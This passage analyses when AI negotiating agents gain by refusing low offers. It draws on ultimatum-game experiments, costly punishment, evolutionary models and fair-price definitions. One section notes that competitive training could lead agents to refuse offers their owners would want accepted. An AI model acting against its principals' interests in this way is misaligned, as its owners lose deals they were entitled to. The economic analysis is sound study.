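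The break-even calculation also assumes that the firm loses only the deal when it refuses an offer. If each refusal costs another 5, perhaps because the firm has to find a new vendor, the break-even share rises to about 45 percent. But some vendors might make a better offer after a refusal. If a fifth of the vendors who didn't believe the rule raised their offers to 50, and refusals had no extra cost, the firm would break even if only 25 percent of vendors believed the rule from the start.

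The calculation should leave out vendors who would have offered 50 anyway, because the rule doesn't affect them. If they make up half of all vendors, the firm needs 40 percent of the other half to believe the rule. The firm also needs to know the surplus, which the examples set at 100.

A vendor may give in even if it thinks the agent is probably bluffing about the rule. If it offers 50, it keeps 50. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 if there is no rule and gets nothing if there is. Offering 50 is better on average if the vendor thinks the probability of a rule is above 37.5 percent.

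### Claims that cost nothing

An AI agent can write "I'm not allowed to accept less than half" whether or not this is true. Suppose 30 percent of firms have a threshold of 50, but every firm's agent claims to have one. The vendor learns nothing from the claim, so it still thinks the probability of a real rule is 30 percent. This is less than 37.5 percent, so the vendor offers 20, and the firms with a real rule lose the deal.

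If 60 percent of firms have a real rule, vendors will offer 50 to any agent that claims to have one. But a firm can then claim to have the rule without adopting it, which lets it still accept a deal when a vendor offers 20 anyway. As more firms do this, the share of claims that are honest falls towards 37.5 percent, where vendors no longer have a reason to offer 50.

People sometimes lie about having delegated a decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment based on the ultimatum game in which proposers could either decide how much to offer or let a third party decide. They could also send the responder a message about who had decided, which the responder could not check. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it. An employee who chooses to make a low offer and blames it on "the system" is doing much the same thing.

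Showing the vendor a copy of the prompt is not much more convincing than telling them about the instruction, since the firm could show one prompt and run another. A later section discusses technical methods that may prove which instructions an agent is using.

### Overruling the agent after a low offer

Even if the vendor knows the rule is real, it may not expect the rule to last. Once the agent has refused an offer of 10, the firm would earn more by overruling the agent than by keeping the rule. A vendor who expects the firm to give in will therefore repeat the offer and wait. Economists use the term "renegotiation" for a change to the agent's contract after bargaining has begun.

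In *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics (2001) studied a seller who can bargain with a buyer in person or send an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its contract with the seller. They found that renegotiation doesn't completely remove the benefit of delegating, because it takes time and delay makes a deal less valuable. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains from delegating.

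Suppose the delay from consulting the firm shrinks the surplus from 100 to 95, and the firm then accepts a tenth of what is left. A vendor who holds out gets 85.5, so it would rather meet any threshold up to 14.5 than wait. A threshold of 14.5 is better for the firm than the 10 it would get without a rule. But a threshold of 40 would fail, because the vendor would hold out and the firm would get only 9.5. For a threshold of 40 to work in this example, the delay would have to destroy a third of the surplus.

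A firm can rewrite its agent's prompt almost instantly, but someone has to review the refused offer first. If the review takes staff time worth 15 and the deal would earn the firm only 10, overruling the agent isn't worthwhile, and a vendor who understands this has no reason to wait for a reversal. A refusal rule may therefore be most believable in small, routine deals that nobody supervises, whereas in a deal worth millions the vendor can expect a manager to review the refusal.

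Being able to consult the principal doesn't always weaken an agent. In another version of the experiment by Schotter and colleagues, principals and agents could consult four times. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, the side with an agent then received an even larger share. The reason isn't clear, because the experimenters didn't report what the principals and agents said to each other.

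Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, found that delegation can remain credible even if contracts can be renegotiated, provided the principal uses several agent firms with different owners. Each agent will then accept only some contracts, because the principal might renegotiate with the other agents. A company that runs many copies of an AI agent doesn't meet this condition, because it controls all of them and can change their instructions together.

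### Paying a penalty for backing down

A principal can make accepting a low offer expensive rather than impossible, as Schelling's buyer did with his bet. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) studied this in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*. In their experiment, which the previous section mentioned, responders announced a threshold and a penalty for accepting less.

Suppose a responder announces a threshold of 50 and a penalty of 20 for accepting less. Accepting 21 would leave the responder with 1 after the penalty, which is better than nothing, so a proposer who expects the responder to care only about money will offer 21 instead of 50. The responder ends up with 1, about what the standard theory predicts without any commitment, and loses the other 20 to the penalty. The penalty has to be at least 50 to make the threshold of 50 credible. The responder then never has to pay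 it, as long as the proposer is willing to offer 50.

Fewer than 40 percent of responders chose a penalty high enough to make their threshold fully credible, even though such penalties tended to bring better offers. They may have wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer also had a firm minimum. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by telling some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept, and the results suggested that it was probably not the reason.

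Women were more likely to choose a penalty that was too low, and so were people who disliked unequal outcomes. The latter group might not need such a large penalty, since they would turn down many unfair offers anyway. But if a vendor assumes that an AI agent and its owner care only about money, only the penalty can convince the vendor that the agent will reject a low offer. In the licence example, a firm that wants at least 30 of the surplus would have to lose at least 30 whenever it paid more than 970, and the vendor would have to be sure that the firm couldn't get the money back.

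## Refusal as costly punishment

A firm can also make a refusal rule believable by building a record, since a vendor who has seen it turn down low offers has some reason to expect it to do so again. People build such records without planning to, because they refuse low offers even from strangers they will never meet again. Economists call this costly punishment, which means accepting a loss to lower the payoff of someone who acted unfairly. Someone who wants profit rather than justice needs to know whether refusing eventually earns back the money it loses.

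### A dislike of being behind

The best-known explanation is that people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones who get less. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, turned this into a formula. If a person gets *x* and the other player gets *y*, the person's utility is

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The number *a* measures how much the person minds each unit they are behind, and *b* measures how much they mind each unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than *a*.

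Suppose the two players are dividing a pie of size 1, and the proposer offers the responder a share *s* of less than half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2*s*, so it is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so neither is behind and it is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if *s* is at least *a*/(1 + 2*a*), which is one third when *a* is 1. In the licence example, a buyer with *a* = 1 would turn down any price above about 967. As *a* grows, the threshold approaches one half but never reaches it.

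The same result describes how much a person will pay to punish. Someone with an *a* of 1 will give up a dollar if doing so costs a better-off opponent at least two. Refusing an offer of $10 out of $100 costs the responder $10 and the proposer $90, so the responder pays about 11 cents for each dollar the proposer loses. At an offer of one third, the proposer loses exactly two dollars for each dollar the responder gives up.

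To fit the results of many ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the population contains four types of people. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the average earnings of a vendor who makes that offer to a random buyer.

| Dislike of being behind (*a*) | Share of people | Smallest acceptable offer out of 100 | Vendor's average earnings from offering it |
|---|---|---|---|
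| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25 | 45 |
| 1 | 30% | 33 | 60 |
| 4 | 10% | 44 | 56 |

A vendor who cares only about money does best by offering 33. Buyers who would have accepted anything also get 33, because the vendor can't tell them apart from the others. They benefit from other people's willingness to refuse without turning down any money themselves.

### When refusing stops working

The model also predicts when people will stop refusing. A refusal makes the outcome more equal only if nobody else takes the deal. If a rival accepts, the responder who refused gets nothing and is still behind the proposer. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which one proposer faced five responders, any of whom could accept. By the fifth round, the lowest offer responders would accept averaged less than 5 percent of the money, and 71 percent of responders would accept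 an offer of zero.

If 30 percent of people would accept anything, a group of five contains at least one such person 83 percent of the time. A firm competing with other buyers for a vendor's last free slot would therefore probably gain little from a refusal rule, because the vendor can sell to somebody else.

A rule to reject unfair offers is unnecessary when the parties making offers compete with each other. In an experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers competed for one responder. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost all the money in every country. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the same result with only two proposers. A firm that can find a second vendor will probably gain more from a rival quote than from any threshold for rejecting offers.

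### Inequality, unkindness or insult

Thresholds alone can't show that people dislike inequality. Chlaß and Miettinen's reciprocity model, in which people are spiteful only towards someone who has treated them badly, predicts the same thresholds if its measure of spite, *θ*, equals *a*/(1 + *a*). A third explanation is that a low offer is an insult. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) describes the view that a proposer makes a low offer only if they think the responder is likely to accept it, and that some people refuse because they don't want to be someone who accepts such treatment.

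Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the division of money the same and changing who chose it. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024) reports that people refuse significantly less often when they believe a computer made the offer. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) cites similar evidence from Sally Blount, and an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which refusals depended on what else the proposer could have offered. The source of the offer and the proposer's alternatives would matter a lot if people were responding to unkindness or an insult, but not if they only disliked inequality.

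The impunity game separates these last two. In this game, the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. Refusing punishes nobody and makes the outcome more unequal, so it makes sense only as a way to reject an insult. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30 to 40 percent of responders still refused unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. They refused at a similar rate when the proposer would never find out.

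Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, got a very different result. In ten sessions with 14 to 18 people each, they had the same participants play both games, 48 rounds in all. Proposers could offer half the points or 20 percent, and did not know which game they were playing. This avoided a problem in earlier studies, where responders had reason to expect worse offers in one game than in the other. Responders refused 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

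The responders reported more anger in the impunity game, where they hardly ever refused. Buskens and colleagues also measured activity in the muscles people use to frown and found that it did not predict refusal. This is fairly strong evidence that most of these people refused because refusing took money from the proposer, although Yamagishi's results suggest that some people refuse for the sake of their dignity.

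A firm that wants profit should do what the people in the Utrecht experiment did and accept a low offer when the vendor would lose nothing from a refusal. Refusing would give the vendor no reason to offer more, and the firm would lose 10 without gaining anything.

### What punishers earn

In the ultimatum game, people can punish only by turning down money. Other experiments let them spend money to punish someone directly, which makes it easier to see who pays and who benefits.

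Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used a public goods game in which each of four players has 20 units and can keep them or put them into a common project. The project pays every player 0.4 for each unit anyone puts in. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24. Without punishment, contributions usually collapse. Fehr and Schmidt report that across a set of these experiments, 73 percent of players contributed nothing by the last round. In an early version of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, where players could pay to reduce each other's earnings, roughly 80 percent contributed everything.

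In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would punish others when they had nothing to gain. They put 240 students into new groups every round, so nobody met the same person twice. A student could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another player. Refusing an offer of 25 out of 100 has the same ratio, since it costs the responder 25 and the proposer 75. In the experiment, 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once.

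For someone who wants profit, whether to punish depends largely on whether the group stays together. Four units of punishment would wipe out the 12 that the player above gains by not contributing. If the offender then contributes everything in the next round, each of the others earns 8 more. In a lasting group, a punisher who pays the whole 4 gets back twice that amount in one round, and the other two members gain the same 8 without paying. If the groups change, the punisher has spent 4 and any benefit goes to the offender's new group. A firm that refuses an offer from a vendor it will never deal with again is in the same position, unless other vendors hear about the refusal.

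People's willingness to punish also depends on where they live. Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), studied 1,762 adults in 15 societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to American students. They played an ultimatum game and a game in which a bystander could punish. The bystander had half as much money as the players were dividing, and could give up a fifth of it to take three times that amount from an unfair proposer. People in every society punished more as the division became more unequal, but how much they punished varied widely. People in societies that punished more also tended to share more when nobody could punish them.

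Using a threshold from experiments with European students everywhere is therefore risky. If people in a place rarely refuse offers, a vendor there may not expect a refusal or understand it as a response to the price. Vendors in places where refusals are common may already be offering enough, in which case the threshold would change nothing.

The strongest evidence against punishing for profit comes from *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), by Anna Dreber and colleagues, in which 104 students in Boston played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner. Some of the students could also pay 1 unit to take 4 from their partner, the same ratio as refusing 20 out of 100, which costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80. This option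 led to more cooperation, but average earnings did not rise, and the people who earned most punished least. When a partner took advantage of them, they usually just stopped cooperating.

Some of this may be luck, since students who happened to meet selfish partners would have earned less and had more reason to punish. The students also could not show a binding rule beforehand, so they paid to punish without getting the main benefit of commitment. Still, the result suggests that a firm should try cheaper responses first, such as making a counteroffer or switching to another vendor. Those are closer to what the successful students did than refusing a deal when the firm has no alternative.

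### How a tough disposition can survive

It is strange that so many people refuse unfair offers if refusing loses them money. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed an explanation that economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. People choose what they like best, but their preferences spread through the population according to how much money or food they bring in. In Güth and Yaari's model, proposers can recognise responders who would refuse a low offer, so they offer them a fair one. These responders never have to carry out their threat, and they earn more than responders who would accept a low offer.

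Many people would like to look vengeful without being vengeful, and proposers may not be able to tell the difference. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, therefore assumed that proposers know only how many people in their group are vengeful. Each person offers everyone else either half the money or a small amount. If the small amount is 10 out of 100, proposers offer half once about 44 percent of the group would refuse the small amount.

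Before that point, a refuser loses 10 on every low offer. But nobody bargains with themselves, so a refuser makes offers to one fewer refuser than an accepter does, which is worth 90. In a group of *N* people, the refuser does better if 10 × (*N* − 1) is less than 90, so the group must have fewer than ten people. With low offers of 1 instead of 10, the limit rises to a hundred.

This model explains how refusing could spread in small groups, but it only weakly supports a refusal rule. Until enough others refuse, the refuser gets ahead of the group only by making everyone else poorer. A lone refuser in the model earns less than it would by accepting, and other companies' losses don't make up the difference for a company's owners.

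In larger populations, refusers need proposers to notice them. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that evolution eliminates tough responders from the ultimatum game if proposers can't directly observe their commitment. But proposers don't have to observe it every time. Akdeniz and van Veelen simulated a population in which proposers sometimes learn the lowest offer a responder will accept before making their own. As this became more common, responders' minimums rose, and so did the offers that proposers made without any information, because they were now more likely to face someone who would refuse a low offer.

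Akdeniz and van Veelen also tested whether refusals are just mistakes. If so, a threshold of zero should be the most common and higher thresholds increasingly rare, since people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. But in data they pooled from eight studies, more people had thresholds between 25 and 50 percent than below 25 percent. They conclude that refusing must have brought some benefit that outweighed its cost.

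Bargainers in these models either refuse low offers or accept them, but toughness can come in degrees. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) models people who convince themselves during a negotiation that the deal is worth less to them than it is. If the other side can see this, it adjusts, and moderate toughness spreads through the population. *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) works through a case in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed bids for an item. Each has a private value for the item, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

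Toughness settles at 10 on each side, so the buyer refuses any price that would leave a gain of less than 10, and the seller does the same. Their formulas give these average earnings:

| | Earnings of each side |
|---|---|
| Neither side is tough | 7.0 and 7.0 |
| One side is tough | 7.4 for the tough side, 5.1 for the other |
| Both sides are tough | 5.4 and 5.4 |

Each side earns more by being tough, whatever the other does, but when both are tough, both earn less than if neither were. The chance of a deal falls from 28 to 18 percent. Even when only one side is tough, it gains only about 5 percent, much less than the gain from a visible threshold in Jena, because here neither side knows whether there is enough surplus to meet a demand.

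### How many better deals repay one refusal

A firm can benefit from refusing an offer only through its own later negotiations. Refusing an offer of *x* costs the firm *x*, and each later deal at the threshold *t* instead of *x* earns back *t* − *x*. The firm therefore needs *x*/(*t* − *x*) improved deals per refusal to break even. With a threshold of 40, one improved deal makes up for three refused offers of 10 or one of 20, but it takes three improved deals to make up for one refused offer of 30.

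Suppose the firm buys from one vendor repeatedly, and after each negotiation there is a 75 percent chance of another, as in Dreber's experiment. On average, three more negotiations will follow. The vendor offers 10 and the agent refuses. If the vendor offers 40 from then on, the firm loses 10 now and gains 90 later, compared with accepting 10 every time. If the vendor never improves its offer and the agent keeps refusing, the firm loses 10 now and 30 later. The rule is worth having if the chance that the vendor gives in after the first refusal is more than one in three.

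A firm that would stop after one failed attempt needs only a one-in-nine chance of success to break even, since it gives up 10 for a chance to gain 90. But a vendor who knows the firm will stop can wait for the next negotiation. If the vendor first offers 30, a refusal that is certain to raise later offers to 40 still only breaks even, because the three later gains of 10 equal the 30 the firm gave up.

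When each negotiation is with a new vendor, a refusal can improve later offers only if someone tells later vendors about it. If only one later vendor in ten hears about the refusal and raises its offer from 10 to 40, the firm needs more than three later negotiations on average to recover the 10 it gave up. It also has to refuse the low offers from the other nine, and the break-even share for these offers is still a quarter of vendors.

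Accepting a low offer can also affect the responder's reputation. In a model by Martin Nowak and colleagues, described by Akdeniz and van Veelen, proposers who learn that a responder once accepted less than they usually offer will lower their offer to that amount. A firm that takes 10 from one vendor may therefore have to take 10 from others who find out. People seem to care who is watching. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) reports that people refused unfair offers significantly more often in public than in private.

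### Refusing without anger

An AI agent doesn't need to dislike inequality to act as if it did. If the surplus is 100, an instruction to refuse offers below 33 leads to the same decisions as an *a* of 1. The results of Buskens and colleagues suggest that even people don't need anger to refuse, as long as refusing has consequences for the proposer. An agent without anger might even serve a firm better, because it wouldn't refuse out of pride when a refusal would cost the vendor nothing.

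An AI negotiator, however, lacks the reputation that makes human refusals effective. Vendors know from experience that many people will turn down 10 out of 100, and they set their offers accordingly without anyone having to announce a rule. They have no such experience with a new software agent, so its owner would first have to lose some deals by refusing low offers to build the reputation that people get from one another's past refusals.

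People are also more forgiving of a low offer if the proposer had no better one to make, whereas an agent with a simple threshold will refuse a vendor whose costs don't allow a lower price. The vendor learns nothing useful from this refusal, because it can't lower its price next time either. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, found that when people sometimes face ultimatums and sometimes divide money as they please, evolution favors a strong taste for reciprocity but little interest in equality as such. This seems sensible for a firm too, since an agent that cared about equality could give money away when it had the stronger bargaining position.

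### Whose reputation is it?

If a thousand firms use the same model to negotiate, a vendor may recognise the model without knowing a particular firm's instructions. Like Huck and Oechssler's proposers, the vendor then knows only how many refusers there are. Suppose the vendor can offer 10 or 40 out of 100, and some firms have told their agents to refuse anything under 40. If more than a third of the firms have this rule, the vendor does better on average by offering 40 and keeping 60 than by offering 10 and keeping 90 only if the firm accepts.

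If 350 of the thousand firms have the rule, all of them receive 40, including the 650 that would have accepted 10. As with any hidden rule, a single firm loses nothing by dropping it. But if 20 firms drop it, the share with the rule falls to 33 percent, and vendors go back to offering everyone 10. This is the same problem as in the public goods game, because each refusal costs one firm 10 but supports a reputation that benefits every firm using the model.

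The company that supplies the model could make refusal the default, which would at least get the share above a third, but firms would still be tempted to switch it off. AI negotiators could also get a reputation for not refusing. The models in Liang and Xu's experiments rarely walked away, and a vendor who expects this may make a low offer even to a firm whose agent has strict orders to refuse.

A firm can build its own reputation for rejecting unfair offers if vendors know whom the agent represents and can link its negotiations. This is easiest for a large buyer such as Walmart. Someone who sells used furniture through an agent and never meets the same buyer twice has almost no reputation to build. Rejecting unfair offers would cost them money and mostly improve the offers that other sellers receive.

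### Could agents learn to punish by themselves?

Developers may also produce agents that refuse unfair offers without instructing them to do so. Many AI systems learn by interacting with one another, and Clifton asked whether this training would lead to costly punishment like that in Henrich's experiments. This was an open question in 2020, and the evolutionary models suggest that the answer depends on how developers set up the training.

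Poulsen's result suggests that refusals should gradually disappear if agents meet random partners, can't recognise them and learn only from their own earnings. This may happen slowly, because an agent that refuses an offer of 1 loses too little to learn much from it. If agents meet the same partners again or can see their past decisions, refusing may bring better offers, and training could reinforce it. Clifton points out that AI agents might also be able to inspect one another's internal workings, which people never could. An agent whose partners can read its threshold is in much the same position as the Jena responders whose thresholds were visible.

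Training could also reward punishment if developers put agents into small groups and keep the top earner in each. An agent can then win by making the others poorer, as in Huck and Oechssler's model, so it might refuse offers that a profit-seeking owner would want it to accept.

Developers could use Akdeniz and van Veelen's test for mistakes to help tell what their agents have learned. They could offer each trained agent every possible share and record its threshold, the smallest share it accepts. If zero is the most common threshold and higher ones are steadily rarer, the refusals are probably left over from incomplete training. A cluster of thresholds around 30 or 40 percent would suggest that training had rewarded refusal. Developers could then check whether the agents that refused had earned more or had only made their rivals earn less.

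## Setting the threshold when the size of the gains is uncertain

Most examples so far have used a surplus of 100 that both sides know. A real firm usually has to guess the vendor's costs. It also has to decide what counts as fair, and common definitions of fairness can give quite different prices for the same deal.

### Five fair prices for one licence

Suppose again that the licence is worth 1,000 to the firm and costs the vendor 900 to supply. The vendor has room for only one more customer and could earn 20 from somebody else. Other firms paid 965 for the same licence last year. The firm's sole owner dislikes risk. If she gains *x* from the deal, the benefit to her is √*x*, so a gain of 40 is worth only twice as much to her as a gain of 10.

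| Definition of a fair deal | Price | Firm's gain | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 950 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 960 | 40 | 60 |
| Market reference price | 965 | 35 | 65 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 969 | 31 | 69 |
| Nash solution | 973 | 27 | 73 |

With equal payoffs, each side gets 50 of the 100. An equal split of the surplus also accounts for the 20 the vendor could earn elsewhere. The deal adds only 80 to what the two sides would have without it, so each gains 40 and the vendor ends up with 60.

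The last two definitions come from the theory of cooperative bargaining. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Here they would maximise √*x* × (80 − *x*), which gives the firm 26.7. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could have gained. This gives the firm 30.6, so the owner gets 62 percent of the benefit she would have had from all 80, and the vendor gets 62 percent of 80.

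If the owner didn't mind risk, both solutions would give a price of 960. Her dislike of risk costs her money because the first few units bring her most of the benefit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the cautious side gets a third of the money under the Nash solution and 38 percent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello gives some evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

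To use a refusal rule, the firm also needs a definition that its agent can calculate. These two solutions are hard to use because neither side can check how much the other dislikes risk. The exception is when both sides care only about money, and then both solutions split the surplus equally. The vendor's alternatives are also hard to check. The responders in Jena who demanded half of all the money seem to have ignored the other side's alternatives.

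A market reference price is the easiest to verify, but it reflects other firms' needs and last year's costs. If this vendor's costs have risen to 970, a rule to pay no more than 965 would prevent any deal, even though a deal would still create a gain of 30.

### Turning a share into a price

An agent can see the price it is offered but not how that price divides the surplus. A price at the earlier limit of 970 gives the firm 30 percent of the surplus only if the vendor's costs are 900. If the costs are 950, the same price gives the firm 60 percent. If they are 975, the limit prevents a deal that would produce a surplus of 25.

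The agent could ask the vendor about its costs, but the vendor has good reason to exaggerate them. If the vendor claims its costs are 980, the surplus appears to be only 20. The firm's 30 percent is then 6, so the agent will pay up to 994.

In *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025) studied how to trade fairly when people have private information. In one of their examples, with values multiplied by 100 here, a seller has no costs and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller can't split each gain equally without knowing the buyer's value, but it can set a price beforehand that is fair on average.

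At a price of 20, the seller gains 16 on average and the buyer gains 32. Each gets 64 percent of the highest average gain they could get, which is 25 for the seller (at a price of 50) and 50 for the buyer (at a price of zero), so the price is fair in Kalai and Smorodinsky's sense. At a price of 33, both sides would gain the same amount on average, about 22 each, but their combined gain would fall from 48 to 44.

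Insisting on equal earnings loses much more of the gains when a few buyers have very high values. Suppose half of buyers value the item at 2 or more, a tenth at 10 or more, and so on up to a maximum of 1,000. The seller then earns 1 on average at any price from 1 to 1,000. If the buyer may not earn more than the seller, together they can earn at most 2 on average, out of a possible gain of almost 8. Babaioff and colleagues proved that equalising the fractions instead can always preserve at least half of the gains achievable without a fairness requirement. When the seller has no costs and buyers' values follow one of many common distributions, a single fixed price preserves at least 85 percent.

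A firm that makes many similar purchases can use the same approach. If it has a rough idea of how vendors' costs vary, it can choose a price limit that is fair on average, though it can't make every deal fair.

### The best fixed demand

A firm that only wants to earn as much as possible faces a simpler problem. Suppose the vendor knows the surplus, can see the agent's threshold and will agree to any deal that doesn't lose money. The firm knows only that the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If it demands *t*, the vendor agrees when the surplus is at least *t*, which has a probability of 1 − *t*/100. On average, the firm earns

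*t* × (1 − *t*/100)

The firm earns the most at *t* = 50, where it earns 25. Half of all deals fail, but they are the smaller ones, so the two sides lose only a quarter of the total gains.

The firm loses little by asking for somewhat less. With a threshold of 40, it earns 24, and only 40 percent of deals fail. The vendor's average profit rises from 12.5 to 18. A firm that wants to keep its vendors, or isn't sure of its estimate, should probably choose a threshold of about 40.

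If the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120, a demand of 80 always succeeds. A demand of 90 fails a quarter of the time and earns only 67.5 on average, and higher demands earn even less. The firm should therefore ask for 80, and no deals fail. In general, when every surplus within a range is equally likely, the best demand is either the smallest possible surplus or half the largest, whichever is higher. With that demand, deals fail only if the largest possible surplus is more than twice the smallest.

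Vendors may resent a demand of 80 when the surplus averages 100. Suppose they refuse any deal that leaves them with less than half of the surplus. The best demand then falls to 25 in the first case and 40 in the second. Half of the deals in the first case still fail, because a vendor will now agree to pay 25 only if the surplus is at least 50. A modest demand doesn't by itself prevent failures when the firm knows so little about the surplus.

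The value of these demands also depends on what vendors would offer without them. If the surplus is between 0 and 100 and vendors would offer a fifth of it to an agent with no threshold, that agent earns 10 on average, so a demand of 50 is a big improvement. But if vendors would offer half anyway, the agent earns 25 on average without losing any deals, and a threshold adds nothing.

### Other buyers and other vendors

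If the firm could gain 20 by buying elsewhere, it loses less by refusing. With a surplus between 0 and 100, its best demand rises from 50 to 60. The firm's reservation value accounts for 20 of that, and the refusal rule for only the other 40. If instead the vendor could earn 20 elsewhere, the firm's best demand falls from 50 to 40. The firm then earns only 16 on average, and 60 percent of deals fail.

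Suppose two vendors, whose surpluses vary independently between 0 and 100, undercut each other until one drops out. The firm gets whatever surplus the losing vendor could have offered, which is 33 on average, and it always gets a deal. That is more than the 25 it could earn on average from one vendor with the best threshold. Adding a threshold of 50 raises its average earnings to 42, but a quarter of purchases fail. With five vendors, the firm earns 67 on average from competition alone, and a threshold adds only about half a unit.

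### Deals that fail without any refusal rule

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that some beneficial trades will fail under any bargaining procedure if each side privately knows its own value and neither can be sure that a deal would benefit both. This holds unless the procedure forces people to take part or an outsider subsidises it. Each side has a reason to misstate its value to get a better price, and removing that reason requires either paying people to be honest or giving up some trades.

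The sealed-bid example in the previous section shows how large the losses can be. The buyer valued the item more than the seller did in half the cases, but they traded in only 28 percent of all cases, even when neither side was tough. Babaioff and colleagues cite a proof that the best procedure always preserves at least about a third of the possible gains.

The result doesn't apply if both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. For example, if the firm's surplus is certain to be between 80 and 120, the vendor's costs are at most 920, so a fixed price of 920 always works.

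Haggling can also reveal some of what the two sides don't know. In Liang and Xu's experiments, only the buyer knew the level of demand, but the language models still captured 95.4 percent of the available surplus, ignoring the cost of delay. They took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. If a firm's agent already captures this much of the surplus, a rigid threshold would have to bring in much better prices to make up for the deals it loses.

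### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

A fixed threshold treats an offer just below it the same as an insulting one. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) suggested a more gradual approach. In his example, two agents play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. If one insists on an arrangement that gives it 14 and the other 9, the other should refuse, because accepting would encourage everyone to make the same demand.

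But suppose the first agent sincerely believes that 13 for itself and 11 for the other is fair. Yudkowsky would accept a compromise that gives the first agent 11 and the other 10. The first agent then gets less than the 12 it would get from equal cooperation, so it gains nothing by having a different idea of fairness. His principle is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

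In a price negotiation, whatever one side gives up goes to the other, so there is no obvious deal that is worse for both, but an agent can make an unfair price worse for the vendor on average by refusing it some of the time. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page last edited in 2016, describes this method for a case where there is 10 to divide and a fair share is 5. A proposer who offers 3 keeps 7 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts slightly less than 5/7 of the time, the proposer earns slightly less than 5 on average and would have done better to offer 5. For any offer *x* below 5, the responder should accept with a probability slightly less than 5/(10 − *x*).

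| Offer out of 10 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | just under 83% | just under 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | just under 71% | just under 5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | just under 63% | just under 5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | just under 56% | just under 5 | 0.6 |

The main advantage of random refusals is that the agent loses much less when the proposer doesn't believe the rule. Suppose vendors who believe it offer 5 and the rest offer 3. A fixed threshold of 5 raises the agent's average earnings only if more than 60 percent of vendors believe it. With random refusals, the agent still earns an average of 2.1 from vendors who don't believe the rule, so the share of believers needed to break even falls to about 30 percent. When an even split is fair, this share is always about half of what a fixed threshold would need.

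However, a vendor who believes the agent will follow this rule has less reason to comply than it would with a fixed threshold. By offering 3, the vendor loses 5 if the agent has a fixed threshold of 5, but almost nothing on average if the agent refuses at random. One reply to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about Yudkowsky's idea, points out that an overoptimistic proposer may hope to get lucky. The firm can reduce this risk by accepting only half of the offers of 3. The vendor would then earn 3.5 on average from such an offer, and the break-even share would rise to 43 percent.

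Refusing too often can reduce the responder's own earnings. One rule, raised in another reply, is to accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. A proposer would then do best by offering about 6.7 out of 10, but the responder would accept this only 44 percent of the time and earn less than 3 on average.

The right chance of accepting an unfair offer also depends on what other responders do. In the *Ultimatum Game* page's example, responders accept an offer of 3 with a probability of 70 percent, which normally makes offering 3 unprofitable. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts it 90 percent of the time, and proposers can't tell who is who, offering 3 becomes profitable again. The other responders then have to refuse more often to make it unprofitable. If half of all responders accept anything, the rest can accept an offer of 3 only about 43 percent of the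 time. If more than five in seven accept anything, offering 3 is profitable even if the others always refuse.

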